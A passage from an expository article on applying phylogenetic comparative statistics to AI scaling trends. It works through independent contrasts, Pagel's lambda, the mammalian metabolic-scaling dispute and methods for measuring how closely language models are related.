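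With so few models, the estimate is also extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 15.7 and a p-value of 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary regression. In the lecture slides *Independent Contrasts*, Lewis (2024) works through an example with four invented species on a tree of the same shape. The correlation between their traits is −0.95 (p = 0.034), but the correlation between the contrasts is only −0.69 (p = 0.51). Lewis measures the second correlation around the average contrast. Because the signs of the contrasts are arbitrary, it should be measured from the origin, which gives −0.63, also not significant.

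### The general form

Grafen put the method into the language of regression in 1989. Each species' error is its deviation from the line, and the errors have covariance σ²C. The entry of C for two species is the length of the path they share, starting from the root. For the four models, C is:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
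| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The estimated coefficients are

(X′C⁻¹X)⁻¹ X′C⁻¹y

where y lists the scores, and X has a column of ones for the intercept and a column of log sizes. This is generalized least squares. If C has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula reduces to ordinary least squares. Otherwise C⁻¹ gives less weight to what relatives have in common and more to how they differ. Here it gives an intercept of 54.3 and a slope of 4.46, the same slope as before. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, showed that contrasts and generalized least squares are functionally identical.

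The method is also closely related to the random effects that statisticians use for grouped data. In the book chapter *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, Ives simulated measurements from 24 stations on four routes and analysed them twice, once with a random intercept for each route and once with the routes represented as a tree with four groups of tips. The two fits had the same likelihood and the same estimated covariance within routes. Phylogenetic regression on a tree with only two levels is therefore equivalent to a random-intercept model. A deeper tree can also represent some members of a family being more closely related than others.

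### Pagel's lambda

Brownian motion on the assumed tree may imply stronger correlations than the data show. The most common adjustment, which Pagel introduced in the late 1990s, multiplies every off-diagonal entry of C by a number λ and leaves the diagonal unchanged (table of models in *Leveraging Comparative Phylogenetics for Evolutionary Medicine*). If the diagonal entries are all 1, the new matrix is λC + (1 − λ)I, where I is the identity matrix. A λ of 1 keeps the full correlations, and a λ of 0 treats the species as independent. For the four models, λ = 0.5 halves the correlation between relatives to 0.4 and gives a slope of 7.05.

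Analysts usually estimate λ from the same data as the slope, which works badly in small samples. Maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, gives λ = 0 for the four models, and therefore the ordinary slope of 8.4. Restricted maximum likelihood, a variant that adjusts for the information used to fit the line, gives λ = 1 and a slope of 4.46. Both methods are standard, and four points are too few to choose between them.

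Larger samples have a milder form of the same problem. Ives simulated a trait in 30 species with a true λ of 0.5, and the usual test did not detect a correlation between relatives (p = 0.12). In repeated simulations, the estimates of λ were too low on average and often clustered at zero. An estimate of zero from a few dozen AI models would therefore be weak evidence that the models are independent.

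### Why more relatives don't pin down an average

The tree also determines how much any number of relatives can contribute. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, studied what happens as the sample grows while the root of the tree stays fixed. The intercept, which represents the ancestor's value, never becomes precise. If k branches leave the root, the shortest has length t, and every tip is at distance T from the root, then

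effective sample size ≤ kT/t

The proof starts with a hypothetical observation of the trait on each of the k branches, at distance t from the root. Those k values would be independent, and everything further up the tree descends from them. Present-day species, however many there are, therefore cannot carry more information about the root than the k values would. In the example with four models, the limit is 2 × 1/0.8 = 2.5. The four models already provide 2.22, so adding even an unlimited number of models from the same two families would help little.

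Real trees show the same pattern. Ané found that 25 plant species were worth 5.54 independent ones for estimating an ancestral flower's diameter, so the confidence interval is more than twice as wide as the raw count suggests. In a tree of 49 mammal species, the equivalent number was only 6.11. On either tree, 15 well-chosen species were nearly as informative as the full set. The best subsets kept as many of the early branches as possible, and an analyst can choose them before collecting any trait data.

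Claims that one group is unusual are even harder to establish. Three of the plants belong to a parasitic family with gigantic flowers. Ané calculates an effective sample size of 2.72 for estimating how much flower size shifted on the branch leading to them, so only a large shift would be detectable.

Slopes are easier to estimate. If the predictor also changes by Brownian motion on the tree, the variance of the estimated slope shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it would for independent species. Each pair of siblings adds new evidence about how the two traits change together, even if the traits' starting values are unknown. This result assumes that the slope is the same throughout the tree, but it may differ between families of AI models.

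### Two claims about human languages

Linguists face the same difficulty, because languages also descend from common ancestors. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tested two well-known associations. The first is that languages with grammatical prefixes tend to have prepositions, while those with grammatical suffixes tend to have postpositions, which follow the noun. Among 422 languages, 92% of the strongly prefixing ones have prepositions, compared with 21% of the strongly suffixing ones. The second association, which Jäger tested on 1,182 languages, is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds.

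Both associations look secure if one treats languages as independent. The correlation is 0.79 for prefixes and prepositions, and 0.39 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.44) for speakers and sounds. Jäger then fitted a model that lets language families differ and lets traits change along a tree by a random walk that is pulled back towards a long-run average.

| | Correlation between families | Correlation of changes along branches |
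|---|---|---|
| Prefixes and prepositions | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.92) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |
| Speakers and number of sounds | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.78) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The first association holds at both levels: as a language moves towards prefixes, it tends to move towards prepositions too. The second holds only as a difference between families. Jäger essentially rules out a direct causal link and concludes that a third factor, probably connected with geography, produces the correlation between families. That is a little too strong, because an influence that takes thousands of years to act might be hard to see between close relatives. Still, these data don't support the idea that a language gains sounds as its population grows.

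The tree improved on simple family groups. A model that treats all members of a family as equally related treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. It also treats a family under a thousand years old like one over ten thousand years old. Adding the tree made the data far more probable in both cases, with log Bayes factors of about 27 and 133 (a Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data).

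The improvement came even though the tree is imperfect. Jäger inferred it from word lists for 105 basic concepts, and it places Greek next to Germanic. Of the 84 established families with at least four languages in the tree, only 59 appear as intact branches. Jäger uses the tree only as a proxy for how similar any two languages should be, not as an accurate history. The analysis also leaves out borrowing between neighbouring languages, much as a tree of AI models would leave out developers copying each other's methods.

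### Whose correlation matters

The matrix C describes the residuals, the parts of the outcome that the predictor leaves unexplained. Revell pointed out in 2010 that checking whether the traits themselves run in families, as users of the method often do, is therefore the wrong test. If a family's models all score highly only because they are all large, score and size both run in the family, but the residuals may be independent once the regression has accounted for size. If they are, an ordinary regression is correct.

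The predictor's distribution still matters because it determines how much harm a mistake about the residuals does. In Ives's simulations with 30 species and correlated residuals, ordinary regression controlled false positives when the predictor was unrelated to the tree, although it often missed real effects. When the predictor also followed the tree, Ives called ordinary regression's false positive rate "horrible". Phylogenetic regression did much better, but even with the right tree it rejected a true null hypothesis in 6.4% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. A bootstrap that simulates data without the effect corrected this.

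Residuals are probably similar within families because the regression omits other traits that family members share. Ives considers this the most likely explanation for species, and notes that the effects of several independent omitted traits don't cancel out, because their covariances add. For AI models, training data quality is an obvious candidate. The correction allows for the noise that such a trait adds, but it doesn't remove the bias if the families with better data also have larger models.

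### A single ancient event

A more damaging criticism is that the method fails in a case very similar to Felsenstein's own. In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) call the view that these methods solve the problem of related species "deeply misleading". They say some methods remain vulnerable to the problem they were supposed to guard against.

The two groups of twenty species give 38 contrasts within the groups and one between them. Suppose that, after scaling, the 38 have a typical size of 1 in both traits and no correlation. Suppose also that one ancient event changed both traits at once, so that the contrast between the groups is 5 in each. The correlation over all 39 contrasts is then 25/(38 + 25) = 0.40, with a p-value of 0.01. If the last contrast is 10 instead, the correlation is 0.72 and the p-value is below one in a million. All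 of this evidence comes from one event. A jump of that size is practically impossible under Brownian motion, so the method must treat it as strong support for a slope.

Events of this kind happen in AI development. If one laboratory adopts a better training method just as it moves to larger models, all descendants of those models inherit both changes.

Uyeda and colleagues propose combining hypothesis tests with a data-driven search for singular events, so that analysts can separate the effects of those events from the effect of the factor they are studying. Analysts can also use estimators that give outliers less influence. In *Robust Phylogenetic Regression*, Adams, Cain and colleagues (2024) found that these estimators are less sensitive to violations of the model and are especially effective with independent contrasts. This makes sense because a contrast isolates the jump in a single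 data point. If the contrasts in the invented case are normally distributed, minimizing absolute instead of squared errors cuts the slope from 0.72 to about 0.35, still above the true within-group slope of zero. A plot of the contrasts would reveal the problem at once.

### The wrong tree

The correction can also make the estimate worse if the tree is wrong. Suppose an analyst of the four models mistakenly pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and keeps the same branch lengths. The slope becomes 9.78 (p = 0.009), compared with 4.46 (p = 0.23) using the correct tree and 8.4 (p = 0.07) without correction. The wrong tree turns the large gap between the families into two supposedly independent differences between close relatives, and the short branches give both differences heavy weight.

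This fits the simulations in *The effects of topological inaccuracy in evolutionary trees* (Symonds, 2002), where errors near the tips of a tree did more damage than errors near its root. For AI models, knowing which checkpoint a fine-tune came from would then matter more than knowing how two laboratories' earliest models were related.

*A Tale of Too Many Trees* (Adams, Roa Lozano and colleagues, 2025) examines a subtler mistake, which is correcting with the wrong tree. A gene's history often differs from the species' history, so a trait may follow a gene's tree and not the species' tree. The researchers simulated pairs of unrelated traits on one of these trees and analysed them with either the same tree or the other, using a thousand datasets for each setting. The false positive rate was about 5% with the right tree but higher with the wrong one, and larger samples made it worse. It reached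 about 50% in one setting with 1,000 species, even though new species formed slowly there, which keeps gene trees and species trees relatively similar.

AI models may also have different trees for different traits. A model's factual knowledge might come mostly from its base model, and its tendency to refuse from whichever model supplied the fine-tuning examples. A regression on factual knowledge would then need a different tree from a regression on refusals.

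Ives scrambled parts of 30-species trees and found that one mistake in the branching made little difference. Two or three mistakes noticeably increased false positives if closely related species had similar predictor values. The same number of mistakes did less harm with 100 species. This doesn't contradict the other simulations, because in those the wrong tree could differ in more places as the number of species grew. As mistakes accumulated in Ives's trees, the results came to resemble those from ignoring the tree.

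Branch lengths can matter more than the branching order. *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* reports regressions across 29 species of log genome size on the log of a quantity that combines population size and mutation rate:

| Method | Branch lengths | Slope | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | none | −1.17 | −25.5 |
| Brownian motion | all equal | −0.33 | −23.5 |
| Brownian motion | from fossils | −0.25 | −32.4 |
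| Brownian motion | from ribosomal RNA | 0.05 | −39.8 |
| Adjustable correlation | all equal | −0.20 | −22.6 |
| Adjustable correlation | from fossils | −1.14 | −25.5 |
| Adjustable correlation | from ribosomal RNA | −1.16 | −25.6 |

The rows use one of two rival branching orders, and switching to the other hardly changes them. The ordinary slope and the last two slopes are highly significant, and the other four do not differ significantly from zero.

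The log-likelihoods (higher means a better fit) help make sense of this disagreement. Brownian motion with fossil or RNA branch lengths fits much worse than no tree at all. When the strength of the correlation was also fitted, those trees no longer had any effect and the slope returned to its ordinary regression value. The best fit in the table uses equal branches and gives a weak slope of −0.20. Its advantage over ordinary regression is statistically significant but modest, so a cautious reader would doubt the relation without ruling it out.

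Analysts can guard against a mismatched tree by trying several plausible trees and comparing how well they fit. Lambda helps only partly, because it can weaken the correlations that a tree implies but can't rearrange them. Adams, Roa Lozano and colleagues found that minimizing absolute errors also helps, though they describe it as an imperfect solution.

Felsenstein offered a fallback that requires much less knowledge of the tree. The analyst picks pairs of close relatives, such that no member is more closely related to a member of another pair than to its own partner, and counts how often the larger member of a pair has the higher outcome. If all six of six pairs agree, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. This method discards at least half of the data and doesn't estimate the slope. But many claims about AI models concern only the direction of a trend, and for those a handful of well-documented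 pairs may be more convincing than a regression that relies on a doubtful tree.

### Does the correction discard real signal?

Westoby, Leishman and Lord objected in 1995 that the correction can remove the effect under study. Related species often live in similar conditions, which may keep their traits alike through ongoing selection. Ancestry and ecology then explain the same variation, and the correction attributes all of it to ancestry, which the data do not justify. Similarly, if a laboratory's models score well because the laboratory can afford to build large ones, a method that puts little weight on differences between laboratories discounts a real effect of size.

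A simulation by Ives shows how much less important a predictor can appear when it follows the tree. The true slope was 0.5 in two datasets of 100 species. Removing the predictor reduced the model's explanatory power, on a likelihood-based measure, by 49% when the predictor was unrelated to the tree, but by only 10% when it followed the tree, because the correlated errors absorbed most of its effect.

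This is a loss of power, not a bias. If the model's assumptions hold, phylogenetic regression estimates the true slope correctly on average even for a predictor that follows the tree, and the interval is wider because the data contain few independent changes. The objection is stronger if the slope between families really differs from the slope within them, because a single corrected slope hides the difference. Felsenstein noted that slopes often change with the taxonomic level of the comparison, a problem that also affects the long dispute over how metabolic rate scales with body size. For the four models, it would be more informative to report both slopes, 2 from two comparisons within families and 10 from one comparison between them.

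## What the dispute over metabolic scaling showed

For most of a century, biologists have argued over whether a mammal's metabolic rate rises as the 2/3 or the 3/4 power of its body mass. This is the best-documented dispute in allometry, the study of how traits change with body size, and the best-documented case of estimating a scaling exponent from related observations. The data grew from 13 species to nearly 700, and several later analyses rejected both exponents.

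The disputed quantity is usually the basal metabolic rate, the power an adult animal uses when it is resting, has digested its last meal and doesn't need to spend energy keeping warm. A tenfold increase in mass multiplies this rate by 4.6 if the exponent is 2/3 and by 5.6 if it is 3/4. The gap grows with the difference in size. A four-tonne elephant weighs 200,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse, so it should use about 3,400 times as much power if the exponent is 2/3 and 9,500 times as much if it is 3/4.

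### Two simple fractions

The case for an exponent of 2/3 comes from geometry. If animals of all sizes had the same shape, their surface area would grow as the square of their length and their mass as its cube, so area would be proportional to the 2/3 power of mass. A resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface and has to produce as much as it loses, so its metabolic rate should also be proportional to the 2/3 power of mass. Max Rubner proposed this rule in 1883.

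In 1932 Max Kleiber analysed 13 species of mammals with average masses from 0.15 to 679 kg. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, refitted his data and got an exponent of 0.738 ± 0.016. Biologists rounded the exponent to 3/4, at first only to make slide-rule calculations easier, according to the review *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*.

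The studies that seemed to confirm Kleiber's result were less independent than they looked. Brody published an influential list of 67 mammals in 1945, but Dodds and colleagues found that 32 of the entries were artificial, most of them calculated from earlier equations. Hemmingsen's 1960 study had 15 data points for mammals, mostly derived from Brody's work. Hemmingsen drew a line with a slope of 0.73 rather than fitting one to the data, because Kleiber and Brody had established that value.

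Biologists had proposed several explanations for the 3/4 exponent since the 1970s, such as McMahon's theory of how bones and tree trunks withstand gravity. The later debate centred on a theory that West, Brown and Enquist published in 1997. *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004) lists its three assumptions: blood vessels branch until they supply every part of the body, the smallest vessels (capillaries) are the same size in every species, and natural selection has minimized the work of moving blood. Metabolic rate is then proportional to the number of capillaries, N, and body mass is proportional to the volume of blood.

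Suppose each vessel splits into n smaller ones. One level closer to the heart, there are 1/n as many vessels, but each has n times the cross-section and n^(1/3) times the length. Each level therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the level below it. The volume of the N capillaries is proportional to N, so the volume of the single vessel at the top is proportional to N · N^(1/3) = N^(4/3). The largest vessels hold most of the blood, so mass is proportional to the 4/3 power of metabolic rate, and metabolic rate to the 3/4 power of mass.

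The theory also predicts that heart rate is proportional to mass to the power of −1/4. Savage and colleagues estimated an exponent of −0.251 from 26 mammals. They also averaged published exponents for a wide range of biological rates and obtained 0.749, with a standard error of 0.007. That standard error is correct only if the exponents are independent estimates, which is doubtful when several studies cover similar animals. Still, they reasonably argue that many correct predictions support a theory more than a single slope could.

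### One set of animals, several exponents

Dodds and colleagues took 2/3 as the null hypothesis and found that the data for mammals below 10 kg did not rule it out. This approach favors 2/3, because a small sample may not rule out any exponent. Kleiber's data, for example, included only five species below 10 kg, which gave 0.667 ± 0.043. White and Seymour also argued for 2/3 in 2003, after removing animals whose measurements they distrusted and adjusting for body temperature. Savage and colleagues replied with a larger dataset and a different way of weighting it.

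Later analyses allowed for ancestry. White, Blackburn and Seymour (2009), in *Phylogenetically Informed Analysis of the Allometry of Mammalian Basal Metabolic Rate*, found that most of the resulting exponents differed significantly from both fractions, so two of its authors had abandoned their earlier position. Capellini, Venditti and Barton (2010), in *Phylogeny and metabolic scaling in mammals*, analysed the same species in three ways:

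| Analysis | Species and method | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodds and colleagues | 391 species | 0.710 | 0.689 to 0.731 |
| Dodds and colleagues | the 357 species below 10 kg | 0.668 | 0.643 to 0.693 |
| White and Seymour | 571 species, some groups removed | 0.686 | 0.672 to 0.700 |
| White and Seymour | 469 species, also adjusted for temperature | 0.675 | 0.662 to 0.688 |
| Savage and colleagues | 626 species | 0.712 | 0.699 to 0.724 |
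| Savage and colleagues | the same, averaged in 52 size classes | 0.737 | 0.711 to 0.762 |
| Capellini and colleagues | 580 species, ancestry ignored | 0.691 | 0.677 to 0.704 |
| Capellini and colleagues | the same, strength of ancestry estimated | 0.718 | 0.697 to 0.738 |
| Capellini and colleagues | the same, full correction for ancestry | 0.743 | 0.717 to 0.769 |

Two of the nine intervals include 2/3, two include 3/4 and five exclude both. The first and last intervals from Capellini and colleagues don't overlap, although they describe the same animals. Each interval accounts for scatter around the line but not for the choice of method, which here moved the exponent further than the scatter would.

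### Which animals to include

White and Seymour removed kangaroos, rabbits, shrews, and hoofed ruminants and their relatives from their analysis. Large plant-eaters take days to digest a meal, and digestion raises the metabolic rate, so measurements of these animals may be too high. Because the animals are also heavy, such errors make the fitted line steeper. Shrews tend to become hyperactive by the time they have finished digesting. Savage and colleagues objected that removing these groups eliminates most of the smallest and largest mammals and cuts the range of masses from 5.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

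Capellini and colleagues tested the argument by removing the same groups from a regression that allowed for ancestry. The exponent was 0.718 with or without them, probably because the large herbivores include many close relatives and the regression already discounts a deviation that a whole group shares.

The records were another source of disagreement. Savage and colleagues found entries for the same species, taken from the same original study, that differed tenfold between compilations. The causes included changed species names, conversion errors and misplaced decimal points.

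Body temperature mattered less. Larger mammals are slightly warmer, and warmth speeds up metabolism. Savage and colleagues calculated that ignoring this raises the exponent by 0.02, a quarter of the difference between 2/3 and 3/4. In *Mammalian Metabolic Allometry*, Sieg, O'Connor and colleagues (2009) estimated the effect at only 0.01 for their 695 species.

Sieg and colleagues also questioned the standard regression, which assumes that each species' mass is known exactly. Errors in mass flatten the fitted slope. Savage and colleagues had defended the method, arguing that masses are much more accurate than metabolic rates, but Sieg and colleagues found that within species the two typically vary by about the same percentage. One alternative, reduced major axis regression, divides the ordinary slope by the correlation coefficient. If mass explains 95% of the variation in metabolic rate, this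 raises an exponent of 0.712 to 0.730. It is debatable whether the exponent should be raised this way, since much of the scatter around the line reflects real differences between species.

### Ancestry and the slopes of different groups

Closely related species strongly resemble each other in both mass and metabolic rate, but less so in their deviations from the line. Capellini and colleagues estimated Pagel's lambda, which measures how strongly shared ancestry correlates those deviations, at 0.85 for all mammals. The fit using this estimate had a log-likelihood of 370, far better than the 279 with full correction for ancestry and the 214 with none.

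They conclude that ignoring ancestry gave the wrong slope in 3 of 11 comparisons, and that full correction did so in 5 of 11. "Wrong" here means different from the slope in the best-fitting model, because nobody knows the true slopes. Still, the result suggests that correcting for ancestry is not a single, well-defined operation. Full correction alone would have supported a slope of 3/4 in almost every group.

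Sieg and colleagues had a tree that left more than half of the branching among species unresolved, so they repeatedly drew random representatives of the unresolved groups and calculated independent contrasts. The contrasts raised the slope a little. Generalized least squares on the full tree gave a lower slope than the contrasts, though the two methods should give the same slope when applied to the same tree.

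A single exponent may also be the wrong thing to estimate. Sieg and colleagues found slopes from 0.5 to 0.85, depending on the group and the regression method. Capellini and colleagues estimated these, with lambda fitted separately for each group:

| Group | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 0.711 | 0.679 to 0.742 |
| Marsupials | 0.724 | 0.695 to 0.753 |
| Bats | 0.766 | 0.697 to 0.835 |
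| Carnivores | 0.773 | 0.699 to 0.846 |
| True insectivores, such as shrews and moles | 0.587 | 0.484 to 0.691 |

The evidence for different slopes is weaker than this table suggests. Capellini and colleagues made 11 comparisons between groups, and all four significant differences involve the insectivores. About two-thirds of the insectivores are shrews, whose basal rate is particularly hard to measure. Their data on field metabolic rate, the energy wild animals use in a day, provide separate evidence for different slopes. The exponent was 0.60 for marsupials and 0.74 for placental mammals, and the difference was highly significant.

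### A straight line through a curve

Part of the disagreement disappears if the relation is curved even on log-log axes. Dodds and colleagues noticed that the exponent rose as they added heavier animals, and Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, reported a slope that increases with mass in collections of 391 and 619 species. Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, then fitted a quadratic equation to 636 species. With x for the base-10 logarithm of mass in grams and B for metabolic rate in watts, it is

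log₁₀B = −1.508 + 0.540x + 0.0322x²

The slope of this curve is 0.540 + 0.0644x, so it increases with size. When the fit also accounted for body temperature, the slope rose from 0.57 for the smallest mammals to 0.87 for the largest.

A straight line fitted to such a curve has a slope that depends on which sizes the sample contains. If b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients of x and x², the least-squares slope is

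b₁ + 2b₂ · (mean of x) + b₂ · (third central moment of x / variance of x)

The last term is zero if the log masses are spread symmetrically around their mean, so a symmetric sample centred on 100 g gives an exponent of 0.67, and one centred on 2 kg gives 0.75. Both sides could therefore be right about their own samples. Kolokotrones and colleagues used this relation to predict the exponents of earlier studies from the distribution of masses in each.

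The curve also explains the effect of averaging species within size classes, as Savage and colleagues did. Of their 626 species, 477 weigh less than 1 kg. They considered this imbalance a bias and expected the size classes to correct it, and also to reduce the influence of related species, which tend to be similar in size. But giving each size class equal weight also moves the centre of the sample towards heavier animals. Because the curve is steeper for heavier animals, this raises the fitted exponent even if no two species are related.

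Capellini and colleagues doubted that the curvature matters. They also found a significant quadratic term (p = 0.0006), but it added only 0.003 to the share of variance explained, and they attributed most of the apparent bend to ancestry. Kolokotrones and colleagues reported the same small improvement, from 95.8% to 96.1%, but considered it important. Kolokotrones and colleagues have the better argument, because when masses span six orders of magnitude, a straight line explains most of the variance in almost any steadily rising curve, so the slope can change a lot even when the quadratic term adds little to the variance explained. Their quadratic term also remained significant when they allowed for ancestry, and their curve predicted the metabolic rates of an orca and an elephant that they had left out of the fit.

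Curvature doesn't explain everything, however. At 10 grams the curve has a slope of 0.60, close to the estimate for insectivores. Most bats are small as well, yet their estimated slope is 0.77.

For the network theory, the direction of the bend is a problem. The exponent of exactly 3/4 applies only to infinitely large animals. In a real animal, the small vessels hold an extra volume of blood proportional to the number of capillaries, so that

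M = c₀B + c₁B^(4/3)

The first term matters most in small animals and pushes their exponent towards 1. The slope should therefore fall towards 3/4 as animals get larger, but in the data it rises. In 2004 Savage and colleagues said the theory predicts unusually high metabolic rates in the smallest mammals, and they counted the shallow slope among small species as evidence for it. The 2010 paper, which Savage co-wrote, shows that the standard theory predicts a curve that bends the other way. It also proposes moving the point at which blood flow changes from pulsing to smooth, which produces a curve that fits nearly as well as the quadratic. The researchers chose this change after seeing the bend in the data, so the good fit is only weak evidence for it.

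### The argument about logarithms

All these analyses fit lines to logarithms. Packard objected to this in several papers and recommended fitting a curve to the original measurements instead. A regression on logarithms assumes that species deviate from the trend by similar percentages, whereas an ordinary fit to the original data assumes that they deviate by similar numbers of watts.

The quadratic equation predicts a metabolic rate of about 0.18 watts for a 20-gram mouse and about 2,900 watts for a four-tonne elephant. If both animals are 10% above the trend, the elephant's squared error in watts is more than 200 million times the mouse's, so a fit in watts would depend almost entirely on the few largest animals.

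Xiao and colleagues argued in 2011 that the choice between fitting the logarithms and fitting the raw data should depend on which kind of scatter the data have. For metabolic rate, the evidence favours logarithms. Dodds and colleagues found that, after taking logarithms, the deviations of mammals below 10 kg showed no significant departure from a normal distribution. The relationship may still curve on log-log axes, so Packard was right to look for a bend there. The remedy is to add a quadratic term on the log scale, as Kolokotrones and colleagues did.

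### Slopes that change with the level of comparison

The exponent for birds depends on whether they are analyzed together or in groups. Lasiewski and Dawson obtained 0.668 for all birds together, but 0.724 for perching birds and 0.723 for the rest. Savage and colleagues explain that perching birds have higher metabolic rates for their size and are mostly smaller, so combining the groups lowers the exponent. This is another example of the difference between within-family and between-family slopes.

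Dodds and colleagues were less sure that the division is meaningful. When another researcher grouped birds by measurement conditions, such as summer or winter, the exponents ranged from 0.668 to 0.735. An analyst who can choose the groups afterwards therefore has some control over the exponent.

Averaging within groups doesn't avoid the difficulty. White and Seymour averaged by genus, family and order, and fitted a line at each level. The highest level had only 17 orders, which are themselves related. Savage and colleagues add that averaging reduces the range of masses by about an order of magnitude and artificially lowers the slope.

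Brain size is the classic example of a slope that changes with taxonomic level. Across all mammals, brain mass rises roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass, but the exponent is usually lower among species of one genus. Biologists long looked for a biological cause, such as brains evolving more slowly than bodies. Venditti, Baker and Barton proposed a simpler explanation in 2024. They found that the relation between the logarithms of brain and body mass is curved, flattening at large sizes, and that fitting straight lines to it produces the differences in slope between groups and between taxonomic levels. The curve for metabolic rate bends the other way, but fitting a straight line to it is the same mistake.

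### What carries over to AI models

Any power law fitted to related species or models can go wrong in these ways. Analysts of AI models can check for most of these problems by adding a quadratic term, refitting the line over different size ranges, and reporting the slope with and without a correction for ancestry. If those slopes differ by more than the width of the confidence interval, the interval is a poor guide to the uncertainty. A larger sample might not help, since adding hundreds of mammal species to the metabolic data led to little agreement.

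In a study of metabolic rate and brain size, Genoud (2018) found that results from fewer than about 100 species often appeared erratic and could change dramatically depending on which species were included. Many AI scaling trends are estimated from fewer than 100 models.

The metabolic dispute also shows how a convenient number can influence later research. Rounding the exponent from 0.738 to 3/4 was harmless for slide-rule calculations, but theorists later tried to explain a value of exactly 3/4, and Hemmingsen drew the expected line through his data instead of fitting one. A published exponent for AI models could have a similar effect, particularly if developers use it to decide how large to make the next model and how much data to train it on. Models built according to the exponent would then be counted as evidence for it.

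That feedback has no counterpart among animals, because nobody designs them. White (2019) showed by simulation that the relation between mass and metabolic rate across species is consistent with long-lasting natural selection on both traits together. The exponent may therefore reflect which combinations of the two traits survived, as well as any physical limit. Developers also select combinations of traits, but they do so deliberately, sometimes copy one another and can change their approach within a single release. A random walk along a family tree therefore describes model development less naturally than it describes evolution.

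Some of the biologists' difficulties are milder for AI. A published model's parameter count is known exactly, so the errors in mass that worried Sieg and colleagues have no equivalent, though outsiders often have to estimate training compute. The greatest advantage is that a developer can train a model at a chosen size, whereas biologists cannot breed a mouse the size of an elephant to measure its metabolism. Experiments can therefore settle a dispute over an exponent, at least at sizes that somebody can afford to train more than once.

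## Measuring how closely AI models are related

Phylogenetic regression requires a number for how closely each pair of models is related. Documentation often doesn't provide one, so researchers estimate it by comparing either the text the models write or their weights. The two methods give roughly similar estimates for fine-tunes but different ones for models that one laboratory trained separately, which supply much of the data behind scaling trends.

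### Comparing what models write

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene (an allele) occurs in each. PhyloLM treats models as populations, prompts as genes, and possible continuations as alleles. The prompts are fragments of mathematical text or computer code. A prompt such as "May the force be with" would be useless because every model continues it the same way. The researchers settled on 128 prompts with 32 sampled continuations each. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation because models divide text into tokens differently.

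If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of two models' samples that have a given continuation, the similarity of the models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose that after a single prompt, one model continues with "choc" in 80% of samples and "vani" in 20%, while another uses each half the time. Then S = 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5) = 0.86, and the distance is 0.15.

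Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models and built trees by neighbour joining, which links two branches at a time. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B, the tree from the mathematical prompts matched their documented ancestry exactly, while the tree from the code prompts had the right branching but the wrong root. Most families formed separate clusters, but OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models, which come from three developers, were mixed together. Each developer had trained on its own version of Common Crawl, so the distance seems to reflect shared data as well as descent.

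*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the meaning of whole answers, so "holiday" and "vacation" count as close, whereas PhyloLM treats them as having nothing in common. The researchers gave 305 models from 153 organisations the same 600 prompts. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a random projection compressed all of a model's lists into one short vector. The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their vectors.

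Wu and colleagues tested the method by using it to distinguish 83 documented pairs of relatives from 83 random pairs. The best version had an AUC of 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM. The test was small, because each of its five repetitions held out only a fifth of the pairs. The distances also depend on the prompts. Two sets of distances computed from different benchmarks had a correlation of 0.78.

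### Comparing weights

Spanner, a method from November 2026, compares models' layers without using their outputs. For each layer, it calculates matrices that describe how the layer relates tokens to one another, using only tokens that all the models share. It then measures the angle D between the spaces that two models' layers span. The angle is 0 for identical models and close to π/2, or 1.571, for unrelated ones. Rearranging a model's internal parts without changing its outputs leaves D unchanged.

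In *Spanner*, the method separated 83 known parent–child pairs from pairs of models made by different laboratories with an AUC of 0.9994, compared with 0.912 for PhyloLM on the same pairs. In one training run, D² also tracked the cumulative learning rate, a measure of how much training has changed a model, with an R² of 0.98. D² is therefore a plausible branch length for recent descent, but it stops being informative once D approaches its maximum.

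The method can also check the parent labels on Hugging Face. For two of the 101 labels checked, the listed parent's weights appeared unrelated to the model's. Eight models listed as derived from Qwen3-1.7B were much closer to its base version, so those labels may be wrong, though the closer match doesn't prove it. An analyst need not rely on labels alone, because comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each costs about $30, excluding download time.

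### Where the two approaches disagree

The table gives median distances reported in *Spanner*. The last two columns convert them to similarities, where 1 means identical models, using e^(−distance) for PhyloLM and cos D for Spanner.

| Relationship | Pairs | PhyloLM distance | Spanner distance | PhyloLM similarity | Spanner similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and its base | 59 | 0.249 | 0.141 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
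| Model before and after much further pretraining | 9 | 0.430 | 1.441 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Parent and a pruned, then distilled, child | 2 | 0.441 | 1.565 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Separately trained, same laboratory | 3,807 | 0.779 | 1.568 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
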